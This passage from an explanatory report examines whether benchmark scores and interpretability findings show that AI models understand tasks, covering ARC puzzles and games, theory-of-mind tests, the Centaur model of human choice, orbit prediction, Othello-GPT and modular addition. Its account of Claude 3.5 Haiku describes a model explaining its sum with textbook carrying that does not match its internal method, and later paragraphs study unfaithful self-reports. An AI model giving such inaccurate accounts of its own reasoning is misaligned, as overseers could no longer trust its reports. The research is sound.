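Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, made it possible to check one rule on many grids. They wrote a program that generates puzzles by combining a scene, a way of choosing objects in it and an operation such as recolouring or moving them. With it they built ConceptARC-100, a set of 1,600 new puzzles, 100 for each of the 16 ConceptARC concepts. Each puzzle has three demonstrations and ten test grids. They reviewed every puzzle by hand and corrected the 6.2 percent that were inconsistent or ambiguous.

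All the models tested were open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. The best was Qwen3.5-27B, which got 63.48 percent of the test grids right. It solved at least one of the ten test grids for 93 percent of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23 percent.

For 70 percent of the puzzles, Qwen got some grids right and others wrong, which does not suggest a model that either has a rule or lacks it. It would have solved all ten grids for about 63 percent of the puzzles if it had fully grasped some rules and failed completely on the rest, and for only about 1 percent if its successes had been independent of the puzzle. A user who saw one right answer would therefore have been unwise to expect the other nine to be right.

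Either a partly right rule or careless execution could cause this pattern. A model that knew the rule but had a 10 percent chance of error on each grid would get all ten right only about 35 percent of the time. Faulty puzzles are a less likely explanation, because between them the models solved all ten grids for 69 percent of the puzzles. The study did not measure how consistently people would solve the puzzles.

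Some of the difficulty came from having only three demonstrations. When Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on three demonstrations per puzzle, it solved all ten test grids for 2 percent of the puzzles. Training it on 24 demonstrations per puzzle raised the figure to 58 percent. More demonstrations can eliminate rules that fitted the earlier ones by accident, just as a fourth question eliminated the odd rule for doubling numbers.

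The names of the concepts can mislead too, because a high score for "counting" may depend on how the solver has to write down the number. In the earlier study, o3 got 80 percent of the "Count" grids right with digits and Python, against 61 percent for people. On ConceptARC-100, "Count" was Qwen's worst concept, at 33 percent. Both the models and the puzzles differ. In the original puzzles, the solver usually has to draw the count as a separate bar. In the new ones, the solver has to draw it as coloured stripes over the grid, which Mondorf and colleagues suggest may be harder.

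The researchers also compared Qwen's internal activity across puzzles after it had read the three demonstrations. In the middle-to-late part of the network, two puzzles with the same operation had more similar activity than two with different operations 73.4 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Grouping the puzzles by concept instead gave 64.5 percent at the same point. When the researchers compared puzzles whose grids looked alike, the figure for operations fell only to 71.6 percent.

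Qwen's internal activity thus grouped puzzles by whether they involved recolouring or moving, even when they otherwise had little in common. This counts against the idea that such a model detects only surface details of each puzzle. But the evidence is correlational. The researchers did not change the activity to see whether the answers changed, so they could not tell whether Qwen used these groupings to solve the puzzles.

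### Frontier scores on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

The strongest models now solve nearly all the puzzles in the puzzle versions of ARC. As of November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results*, a table kept by the foundation that runs the benchmarks, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5 percent on the original ARC and 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 are within about two points of it on both. ARC-AGI-2 is hard for machines but does not require expertise, since at least two untrained members of the public solved each of its puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

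These scores show that current models can find and apply unfamiliar rules far more often than o3 or GPT-5.2 could. The benchmark still checks only the grid, so the scores don't measure how many correct grids came from the intended rules. Nobody seems to have published a classification of GPT-6.2's rules like the one for o3.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore to work out the rules and the goal, then plan a way to win. Every frontier model scored below 1 percent at the benchmark's release, as Buntz reported in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (2026). By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100 percent.

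Scores on these games depend heavily on the setup. A model can play in a standard setup or in one adapted to its maker's own software, and the two differ in what the model can remember. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* explains that the standard setup discarded the model's private reasoning and cut off older parts of the conversation. The adapted setup keeps the reasoning between moves and summarises the conversation when it grows too long.

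In the standard setup, the model plays rather like a person who forgets their thoughts after every move and has only their notes to go on. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored between 96.7 and 99.9 percent at every level of reasoning effort with the adapted setup, but between 17.5 and 62.7 percent with the standard one. The lower scores therefore probably reflect trouble keeping useful notes more than an inability to work out the games.

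ARC Prize reports both scores because the standard setup compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the adapted one measures what a model can do with the memory features its maker designed for it. Results with GPT-6 Astra should be closer to the higher score in products that keep its reasoning, but not in software that discards it.

Some shortcuts are harder to sustain in the games than in the puzzles, because a player who has misunderstood a game can see its next move fail, whereas an ARC solver gets no such feedback before submitting a grid. GPT-6 Astra also learned quickly, using fewer actions than the typical person on 96 percent of the levels. Its notes recorded the positions of objects and the effects of controls in a compact code. Both are better signs of a working grasp of the games than a final score alone.

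How far that grasp extends is less clear. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, called the system impressive but wrote that the key question was how robustly it could build such models of a game. ARC Prize likewise does not treat the result as proof of general intelligence. Its games have fixed goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. A perfect score is therefore much better evidence of how the system would perform in another game of this kind than in work where the goals are vague and the results of an action vary.

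## False-belief stories and the Centaur model of human choice

Altering a question can also help show how a system answers questions about people. Psychologists study *theory of mind*, the ability to reason about what others believe, know and want, by telling short stories in which a character is mistaken. In one story, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box. John comes home, not knowing what has happened, and should look for the cat in the basket, where he left it. Children usually begin to get such questions right at about four.

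Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, gave 40 of these false-belief tests to several models. GPT-3.5 solved 90 percent of them, about as many as seven-year-olds do, and GPT-4 solved 95 percent. Kosinski suggested that an ability like theory of mind may have emerged as a by-product of the models' improving language skills.

### Small changes that broke the result

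GPT-3.5 gave "basket" a probability of 98 percent in the cat story. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, then changed that story in four ways, each of which should have made the cat's new location the right answer. GPT-3.5 still chose the old one:

- With see-through containers, it gave a probability of 94 percent to John thinking the cat was where he had left it.
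- With the cat *on* the basket and then *on* the box, and John looking around the room, the figure was 97 percent.
- When Mark phoned John to say he was going to move the cat, and John believed him, it was again 97 percent.
- When the question was what Mark thought, it was 99 percent, although Mark had moved the cat himself.

Ullman also made four changes to a story in which Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". In the most extreme version, Sam has filled the bag and written the label herself. GPT-3.5 gave an 87 percent probability that she believed the bag held chocolate. In another version, an accidental extra space between two sentences seems to have changed one of the model's answers from popcorn to chocolate.

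Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than an average score. If a machine gets 100 easy multiplications right but fails completely on 213 × 261, the failure suggests that it memorised the easy answers, not that it is 99 percent of the way to multiplying.

Kosinski (2023) replied in a revised version of the study, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, that eight examples based on two of the 40 tests cannot show how often a model fails. A model can also fail for other reasons, and GPT-3.5 might not have understood what "transparent" means. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) found some support for this. Models often failed the see-through version of the popcorn story because they missed that someone who sees a transparent container knows what is in it.

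Kosinski was right about the failure rate, but Ullman's examples are still good evidence about how GPT-3.5 reached its answers. Trouble with transparency cannot explain why the model predicted that Mark would be wrong about the location of a cat he had moved himself. A rule that the character always expects the object to be in its first location would explain both that error and the correct answers to the original story.

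Kosinski's revised tests included a check for this kind of rule. Each false-belief story came with three near-copies in which the character was not mistaken, for instance because John watched Mark move the cat. Kosinski also added a version of each story with the two locations swapped, making eight stories in all. A model solved a test only if it answered all 16 questions about these stories correctly. GPT-3.5's score fell from 90 to 60 percent when Kosinski revised the original stories on reviewers' advice, and to 20 percent with the new controls. GPT-4's fell only from 95 to 75 percent.

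Part of that fall comes from the strict scoring, because even occasional mistakes make 16 right answers in a row unlikely. Kosinski equated GPT-4's score of 75 percent with the performance of six-year-olds, but the comparison is loose because studies of children usually use less strict scoring.

### Reasoning models on new stories

Ullman's stories have been public since 2023, so later models may have been trained on them. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, therefore wrote a new story for each of his eight changes. They tested four reasoning models and also ran one of them, Claude, with its reasoning switched off. All the models scored almost perfectly on standard false-belief tests.

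The paper reports scores for seven of the eight changes, with two questions on each. A model got a full point if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. It could get half a point if it came close, or if it first answered wrongly and corrected itself when asked why.

| Model | Five of the changes (10 points) | Object in see-through containers (2 points) | Object on top of containers (2 points) |
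|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 3 mini | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 8.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude, without reasoning | 7 | 0 | 0 |

This is a large improvement on GPT-3.5, and reasoning seems to have helped. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake would believe the label. When asked why, it changed its answer to toys, which earned half a point. Anyone who read only the first answer would have been misled, so the scores slightly overstate the accuracy users would see.

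Nearly every model failed on two of the changed stories, both about a flower. In one, Adu leaves the flower in a transparent bag of water and Lin moves it to an aquarium. In the other, Adu leaves it on a chest and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Adu can see the flower in its new place when he comes back, but the models mostly answered that he would look in the old one. De Haan and colleagues suggest that people find this easy because they picture the room, whereas a language model has to work it out from the words. The models did well on a story about a see-through shoe box, but that story stated that its contents were visible.

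Another possibility is that the models recognised the plot and gave its usual answer. Claude's reasoning about the flower on the chest described the story as "a classic false belief task" and contained nothing about what Adu would see. De Haan and colleagues doubt this explanation because recognising one plot would not account for the models' success on other kinds of theory-of-mind test, but it could still account for these two failures.

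The zeros may also be too harsh. In Ullman's story about the cat on the basket, John looks around the room, but the new version leaves that sentence out. The question is where Adu "will look for" the flower, which suggests that he has not seen it yet. A careful reader might well answer that he would go to the chest first. The researchers did not give the new stories to people, so nobody knows how many would give that answer.

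Benchmark results that de Haan and colleagues took from a 2025 study by Hyunwoo Kim and others give clearer evidence of a bias. On a reworded set of stories like the one about the cat, OpenAI's o1-preview answered 100 percent of the false-belief questions correctly, but only 36 percent of the questions about characters whose beliefs were true. GPT-4o, which does not write out reasoning first, scored 38.5 percent on false beliefs and 80.5 percent on true ones. A model that assumed every character was mistaken would score 100 and 0, so o1-preview's answers were closer to that rule than its perfect score on false beliefs would suggest. Not every reasoning model showed this pattern, as DeepSeek-R1 scored 77 and 59.5 percent.

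In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) looked inside a model to see how it reaches the right answer. They mainly studied Qwen2.5-14B, a small model by current standards. It has 1,920 attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. The researchers copied one head's output at a time from one story into another and measured how much the answer shifted.

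One group of heads responded when a character's belief no longer matched the world, and a later group retrieved the answer. The first group responded similarly when an old photograph no longer matched the scene, or when a copied list in a computer program no longer matched the original. Sahin and colleagues then measured how the activity of 22 of these heads differed between outdated and up-to-date photographs. Adding that difference while the model processed a story about beliefs shifted its answer as strongly as adding a difference measured from belief stories.

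The model therefore relied at least partly on a general method for tracking outdated records. This is better than relying on a memorised plot because it can work for new stories and even for computer code. It could still fail when the hard part is deciding whether a character has noticed the change, as in the stories about the flower.

### What Centaur predicted

Centaur's answer to a question counts as right when it matches what a particular person chose. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe the model in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They made it by fine-tuning (further training) the LLM Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments. They turned each person's session into text that gave the instructions and described every round, including what the person saw and which key they pressed, and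 Centaur learned to predict the key.

Centaur was trained on data from 90 percent of the participants and tested on the rest. The score was the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training scored 0.58, and models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments scored 0.56. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 64, 56 and 57 percent for the person's choice. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

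Centaur also did well on experiments that were not in its training data. One was a familiar decision task retold with magic carpets instead of spaceships. In another, people chose among three options that paid out different rewards, while the closest experiments in the training data had two options. Centaur scored 0.42 on that experiment and a specialised model scored 0.98, where lower scores are better.

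Binz and colleagues concluded that Centaur can "predict and simulate human behaviour" in any experiment that can be put into words. They presented it only as a step towards a unified theory of the mind.

### Taking the question away

A simple way to check whether a system uses a question is to remove the question, much as Pfungst removed the questioner's cues. If the answers stay good, they did not depend on the question. Researchers had already used this control on reading tests. In some of those tests, "All above choices are correct" was the right option so often that models learned to pick it even when it was wrong.

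Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, applied the control to the four tasks on which Centaur predicted people best. In one, people learned which trees to plant in two gardens. In each round they saw how leafy and how branchy a tree was, then pressed one key to plant it or another to reject it. Liu and Ding changed the text in three ways:

- **No instructions.** They deleted the description of the task but kept the account of each round. A model that needed the instructions should have dropped to about chance, and below the specialised models.
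- **Only the choices.** They deleted everything except the keys the person had pressed. With no trees, gardens or points, a model that based its predictions on the task should again have been near chance.
- **A misleading instruction.** They replaced the instructions with an order to output J every time the model saw the marker that comes before a choice, whatever else the text said. An obedient model would always have answered J and so predicted people very badly.

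Centaur did better on these tests than it should have if it were relying on the instructions. With no instructions, and with the misleading instruction, it still beat the specialised models on all four tasks and ordinary Llama on two. Given only the choices, it beat the specialised models on two of the four. Liu and Ding concluded that it does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

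A list of key presses can be informative because people's choices follow patterns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone choosing between two keys repeats their last choice 80 percent of the time. Guessing would score ln 2 ≈ 0.69. A rule that always gives the last key a probability of 0.8 would score

−(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) ≈ 0.50,

without any information about what the keys do. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, had already found that much of Centaur's advantage came from such links between one choice and the next.

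Some of the three changes are better tests than others. Removing the instructions proves little, because a reader could work out most of the task from the account of each round, which includes the fact that planting a tree would have earned 50 points. Liu and Ding recognised this problem and added the misleading instruction to deal with it.

That test also has a weakness, because Centaur is supposed to predict a person's choices, not obey the instruction. The text after the order to output J showed someone pressing other keys as well, so a good predictor would infer that this person was not following the order. A fairer test would change an instruction in a way that changes what people do, then check whether Centaur's predictions change too. This objection does not apply to the version with only the choices, so its two successes are the strongest evidence of a shortcut.

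On all four tasks, Centaur also did significantly better with the original text than with any of the three altered ones, so it used some of what Liu and Ding removed. They acknowledge this, but add that the original text may have helped partly because it looked like the training material. If a system still scores well after a question is removed, it didn't need the question to score well, but it may still use the question when it is there.

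### Replies and a larger test

Centaur's success with new participants is only weak evidence against a shortcut. Other people in the same experiments tend to repeat or alternate their choices in similar ways, so the shortcut would work for them too, just as recognising the hospital worked for new patients at the same hospitals. The new experiments are better evidence, but even there a habit such as staying with an option that pays well could carry over from two options to three.

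A stronger reply is that Liu and Ding retested only four tasks. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute made this point in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, but said that Liu and Ding had done enough "to shift the burden of proof", even though they had not refuted the broader programme. The Centaur team had not answered Live Science's questions about the findings when it published the article. The article wrongly gives Liu and Ding's misleading instruction as "Please choose option A".

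Oh and Gobet (2026) ran a much larger test in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, though not on Centaur itself. They trained 14 smaller models on the same data and removed parts of the text across about 30 experiments. In one condition, they kept the person's choices and the layout of each round but replaced the details of what the person saw and won with generic words. The models lost 75.7 percent of what they had learned and did worse than chance.

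This is good evidence that choice patterns alone do not explain how such models work in most experiments. The 75.7 percent figure could overstate how much the models depended on the details, since a model that only lacked information should have fallen to chance, not below it. The unfamiliar wording probably also misled the models. The result is compatible with Liu and Ding's, because choice patterns may be enough in a few tasks but not in most.

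Oh and Gobet's other experiments show that a model's good score on new participants reveals little about how it will do on new experiments. Eight of their models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, scored between 0.51 and 0.54 on new participants in the original experiments, about as well as Centaur. On 18 new experiments, they scored between 0.79 and 1.03. All 14 models beat the best model without the extra training on the original experiments, but only three did so on the new ones.

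### Predicting a choice and explaining it

Some critics would object to the larger claims made for Centaur even if it used every word of the instructions. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that a theory of the mind has to propose mechanisms, and that those mechanisms must rule out some behaviour. No serious theory of memory, for example, allows recall of events to get easier as time passes. A model like Centaur could learn that pattern as readily as the real one if someone trained it on suitable data. They call Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour "sans cognition".

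Binz and colleagues checked that Centaur fails to predict non-human behaviour. In a set of economic games, it predicted people's responses with 64 percent accuracy and an artificial player's with 35 percent. This shows that the finished model is tuned to people, but it doesn't answer Orr and colleagues' objection that the same method would have fitted a different species just as well.

A model's match with people's choices also doesn't show which mechanism produced it. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) tested other language models on a task that psychologists use to tell planning ahead from repeating whatever was rewarded. These models had no special training on the task, only information about how it worked. They matched people's behaviour about as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences were not statistically significant.

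Prediction without explanation can still be useful to psychologists. Oh and Gobet say that models like theirs "explain nothing about how a choice is generated", but can estimate how predictable people are in a given experiment. If such a model predicts choices much better than the leading theory, the theory is missing something. The estimate of predictability is trustworthy only for the kinds of experiment in the training data, and only if the model uses the same information as the participants.

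## What inspecting models that predict orbits and add numbers reveals

Critics of Centaur argued that predicting behaviour is different from explaining it, but nobody knows the mechanism behind human choices. Planetary motion allows a cleaner test because physicists know the law that governs it. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by the force of gravity, and physicists could also use his laws to solve problems that Kepler's could not.

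In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a neural network that predicts orbits has also learned Newton's mechanics. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, on 10 million simulated solar systems. The simulations followed Newton's laws, but the network received only lists of coordinates. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Planets move little between observations, so guessing that a planet will stay put is already fairly accurate, but the network's squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that guess's.

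### Looking for Newton's law

The researchers then examined how the network generalised from a few examples. Someone who knows Newton's laws can work out a lot from a few measurements, because the laws rule out most of the patterns that would fit those measurements. A learner's tendency to favour some patterns over others is called its *inductive bias*.

In Newton's mechanics, a planet's motion depends on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies involved. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets in which the number to predict was a simple function of those quantities, and trained a separate copy of the network on each. If the network relied on those quantities, it should have made similar predictions for orbits where they were similar. Instead, the network made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in very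 similar ones.

They also tested the network on force itself. By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G × m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers gave the network the true force at 1 percent of the points in our own solar system and trained it to predict the rest, which it did poorly. They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in a larger set of 10,000 solar systems. To describe its predictions, they used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five samples, which they called galaxies.

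| Sample | Formula found for the predicted force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of these resembles Newton's law, and three leave out distance. The same search did find the law in all five samples when the researchers ran it on predictions from a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

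Vafa and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that the network was not using Newton's law. Their conclusion that it behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample goes a little too far. The five samples were random draws from one network's predictions, so the formulas probably differ because no short formula described those predictions well.

The researchers also tested three LLMs, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training text included plenty of physics. For each of five solar systems, a model received 450 positions of a planet and the true strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The prompt described the planet and its sun but did not label the numbers as forces. Most predictions were poor. The formulas fitted to them were simpler than the network's, but none included distance, and for o3 and Gemini the force was just proportional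 to one of the masses.

This is weaker evidence than the main experiment because five solar systems provide only five pairs of masses for a formula to fit, and each answer required hundreds of numbers. All three models could presumably have stated Newton's law on request, so their failure resembles that of models that define a concept correctly but misapply it. However, recognising an unlabelled quantity as a force is harder than using a law whose name appears in the question.

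### Why the orbit network missed the law

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues presented the coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own code. The codes were random at first, so the network had to learn from the data which bins were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues tried to read positions from the trained codes, the fit had an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network needs reliable distances to work out a force that depends on them.

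Liu and colleagues trained new networks on simpler data, using continuous coordinates, and varied how many past positions a network could use. With 100 positions, the network's internal activity encoded the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, it encoded the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). The researchers call the first kind of network Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

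A little mechanics shows why two positions favour the force. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

The first two terms keep the planet moving in a straight line at its current speed, and the last one bends its path towards the sun. A network given only two positions has to compute the acceleration or something equivalent. All the planets in this simulation orbited a sun of the same mass, so the acceleration depended only on where the planet was. This relationship is much easier to learn than the law Vafa and colleagues were looking for, in which the masses also vary.

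The Keplerian network predicted positions more accurately, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. Anyone who chose between the two networks by accuracy would therefore have picked the one that represented force less well. Liu and colleagues speculate, but have not tested, that the Newtonian kind would do better in situations unlike its training data. Performance in such situations matters in practice because, according to MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, people already use predictive systems to estimate the properties of chemical compounds that nobody has made.

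### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Unlike the orbit network, an LLM will describe a method if asked how it reached an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compared such a description with what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million *features*, units that often respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. They could then trace which features contributed to an answer and check the result by changing those features in the original model.

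For 36 + 59, they found two paths running in parallel:

- A rough path estimates the size of the sum. Features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92.
- An exact path finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

Together these give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The exact path works like a memorised table of one-digit sums, which many people also use, but this account includes no step equivalent to carrying a 1.

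The researchers also had Claude answer the question in one word and then briefly explain how it got the answer. Claude said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. When the researchers traced this answer, they found the same kinds of features as before. Claude had to answer in one word, so the answer could not have depended on any written-out carrying.

The model's explanation described a correct way to add, but not the way it had reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that this happens because the model learns to explain and to add in different ways. It learns to explain by imitating its training text, in which people who write about addition describe carrying. It learns to add through many small adjustments that make its answers more accurate, whatever method results, so its explanation need not match its method.

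### What the textbook explanation is worth

Claude would probably have described carrying no matter how it had arrived at 95, so the explanation adds almost nothing to what the answer showed about its method. A wrong answer might not have revealed the method either. If the rough path had given 88, the nearest number ending in 5 would have been 85, which is also what a pupil gets by forgetting to carry.

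A reader can still use the explanation to check that 95 is right, but it would be a mistake to use it to predict how Claude will do on other sums. The schoolbook method works for numbers of any length, while combining an estimate with a last digit works only if the estimate is within five of the true sum. Estimating that closely gets harder as the numbers grow, unless other paths supply the remaining digits.

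People can't report everything that happens in their heads either, as Anthropic noted when it announced the study. But a pupil who describes carrying has usually been taught to carry and practised it on paper, so the pupil's description is better evidence than Claude's.

Claude still did more than recall memorised answers, because it used the same piece of arithmetic in very different settings. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active in a table of astronomical observations and in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. In the citation, it helped the model predict the year of publication, 1995, which is 36 years after 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. By Millière and Rathkopf's standard, a method does not have to be human to count as competence, so a false explanation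 is not evidence that the method behind an answer is unsound.

### Networks that learned a board and a rule

Some philosophers think that mechanisms inside a network can amount to understanding. In Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, understanding consists in grasping connections, and it comes in three tiers:

1. Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of one thing. Claude 3 Sonnet, for instance, had a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers amplified it, the model claimed to be the bridge.
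2. State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, and can keep track of facts that change.
3. Principled understanding replaces a collection of separate facts with a rule that generates them.

Their main evidence that models keep track of changing facts comes from Othello, a game played on an eight-by-eight board. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs, the discs are flipped to the player's colour, so a disc can change colour many times. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a network that learned to continue lists of moves with legal ones without ever being given the board or the rules. It still produced legal moves well when the researchers left about a quarter of the possible games out of its training.

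The researchers trained a separate program, called a probe, to work out the contents of each square from the network's internal activity, with an error rate as low as 1.7 percent. A probe can find information that a network never uses (also a reason to doubt Qwen's internal groupings of puzzle operations), so the researchers edited the internal board, for example by changing the colour of a disc. The network then chose moves that were legal on the edited board but not on the real one, which is strong evidence that it was using the internal board.

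The first simple probes had failed because they were trained to detect black and white discs. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that simple probes work well when trained to detect "mine" and "yours" instead, because the network represents each disc as belonging to either the player about to move or the opponent. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the account that emerged from this research, in which the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to find legal moves.

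Vafa and colleagues' tests of Othello networks complicate this account. Their transformer's top choice of move was legal 99.9 percent of the time. But when they trained copies of it on small new tasks that depended on the board, the copies tended to treat two different boards alike if they allowed the same moves. They also trained another network to reconstruct the board, and it often got some squares wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged.

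Learning to predict moves had nevertheless taught the transformer a lot about the board. After further training to judge which colour had more discs, it was right 96 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the same kind of network without the earlier training. An internal representation of the board can evidently be good enough for choosing legal moves, and useful for related tasks, without guiding everything the network later learns.

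The clearest example of a network learning a rule is Neel Nanda and colleagues' 2023 experiment on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. Their clock had 113 positions, so 55 + 71 gave 13 (126 − 113). The network first memorised its training examples and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 percent.

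The researchers found that the network had learned to add by turning around a circle. It represented each number as an angle and added the angles of a and b. It then gave each possible answer c a score based on

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where k is the number of times the numbers 0 to 112 wrap around the circle. The score reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer, and the wrapping happens automatically because a full turn leads back to the same point.

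One circle would not be precise enough. The right answer to 55 + 71 modulo 113 is 13, which scores 1 with k = 1, but 14 scores 0.998. A circle with k = 20, for example, gives 14 only 0.44 but gives 30 a score of 0.998. Since 30 scores just 0.59 with k = 1, adding the two scores puts 13 well above both 14 and 30. The network combined five circles in this way.

Nanda and colleagues disabled parts of the network at different stages of training and found that it had built the general method gradually, alongside its memorised answers. Accuracy on new sums became nearly perfect only later, as training removed the memorised answers, so for a time the scores understated what the network had learned.

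On this one narrow subject, this network meets the report's working definition of understanding about as well as any system could. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, so anyone could also confirm its reliability by trying them all. Inspection is more valuable when there are too many possible questions to try, but people ask such questions of large models, which are much harder to inspect.

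### A mixture of mechanisms

Beckmann and Queloz point out a difficulty in making forecasts from such findings. An LLM usually has several mechanisms for the same task, which they call a "motley mix", and the good ones do not always determine its answer. Their summary of the work on 36 + 59 includes a further path that gives the last two digits of the sum. Othello-GPT seemed to rely less on its internal board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules were enough by then.

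They also describe research on a model that had a mechanism for recognising valid argument forms. But the model was less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than an equally valid one that all apples are fruits, because other mechanisms responded to how plausible the statements were. Finding the logical mechanism would not have justified trusting the model's judgement of every argument.

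Beckmann and Queloz conclude that even when a model answers a broad range of questions correctly, its answers cannot show whether it relies on a few unifying principles or many shortcuts. That seems too strong, since altering the questions can make a particular shortcut fail, and inspecting the model can suggest new shortcuts to test.

### What inspection can establish

If researchers change a feature and the answer changes as they predicted, they have good evidence that the feature contributed to that answer. They have much weaker evidence that nothing else did, or that the same feature will matter for the next question. Failing to find a mechanism is even weaker evidence that none exists, as the search for black and white discs in Othello-GPT showed. Liu and colleagues also note that they could find force with their probes only because they already knew to look for it.

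Inspection also gives an incomplete picture when it works. Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They chose which examples to present, so the examples show that certain mechanisms exist but not how common they are.

The gap between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it may be widening. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls this the interpretability gap. It also lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of inspecting models. A convincing diagram of a mechanism can mislead people much as a convincing answer can.

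Other recent work focuses on what models report about themselves. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) argues that reading more explanations cannot settle whether they are accurate. Suppose researchers know that a hint changed a model's answer, but the model's explanation doesn't mention the hint. The process that produced the explanation may have been unaffected by the hint, or it may have used the hint without mentioning it. The text would be the same in both cases, so researchers would have to look inside the model to tell them apart.

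A model's accurate reports about itself can be ambiguous too. Models trained to predict their own behaviour do so better than other models can, which suggests that they have some special access to themselves. But *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites a study of judgements about language in which similarity between models explained most of this advantage. The paper proposes a stricter criterion, that a model's decision and its report should share part of the same internal computation. Accuracy is not enough because a report can be true by coincidence. If Claude had happened to add by carrying, its imitation of a textbook's account of carrying would have described its method correctly.

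Training may make such reports more reliable. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) investigates whether models can learn to describe their internal workings, and whether they can describe their own better than those of other models. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* reports that models need much less training data to explain themselves than to explain another model. If that holds for ordinary questions, a model's account of its method could become useful evidence. Researchers would still have to check a sample of accounts against the model's internal activity to see how often they are true.

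## Medical exam scores and advice to patients

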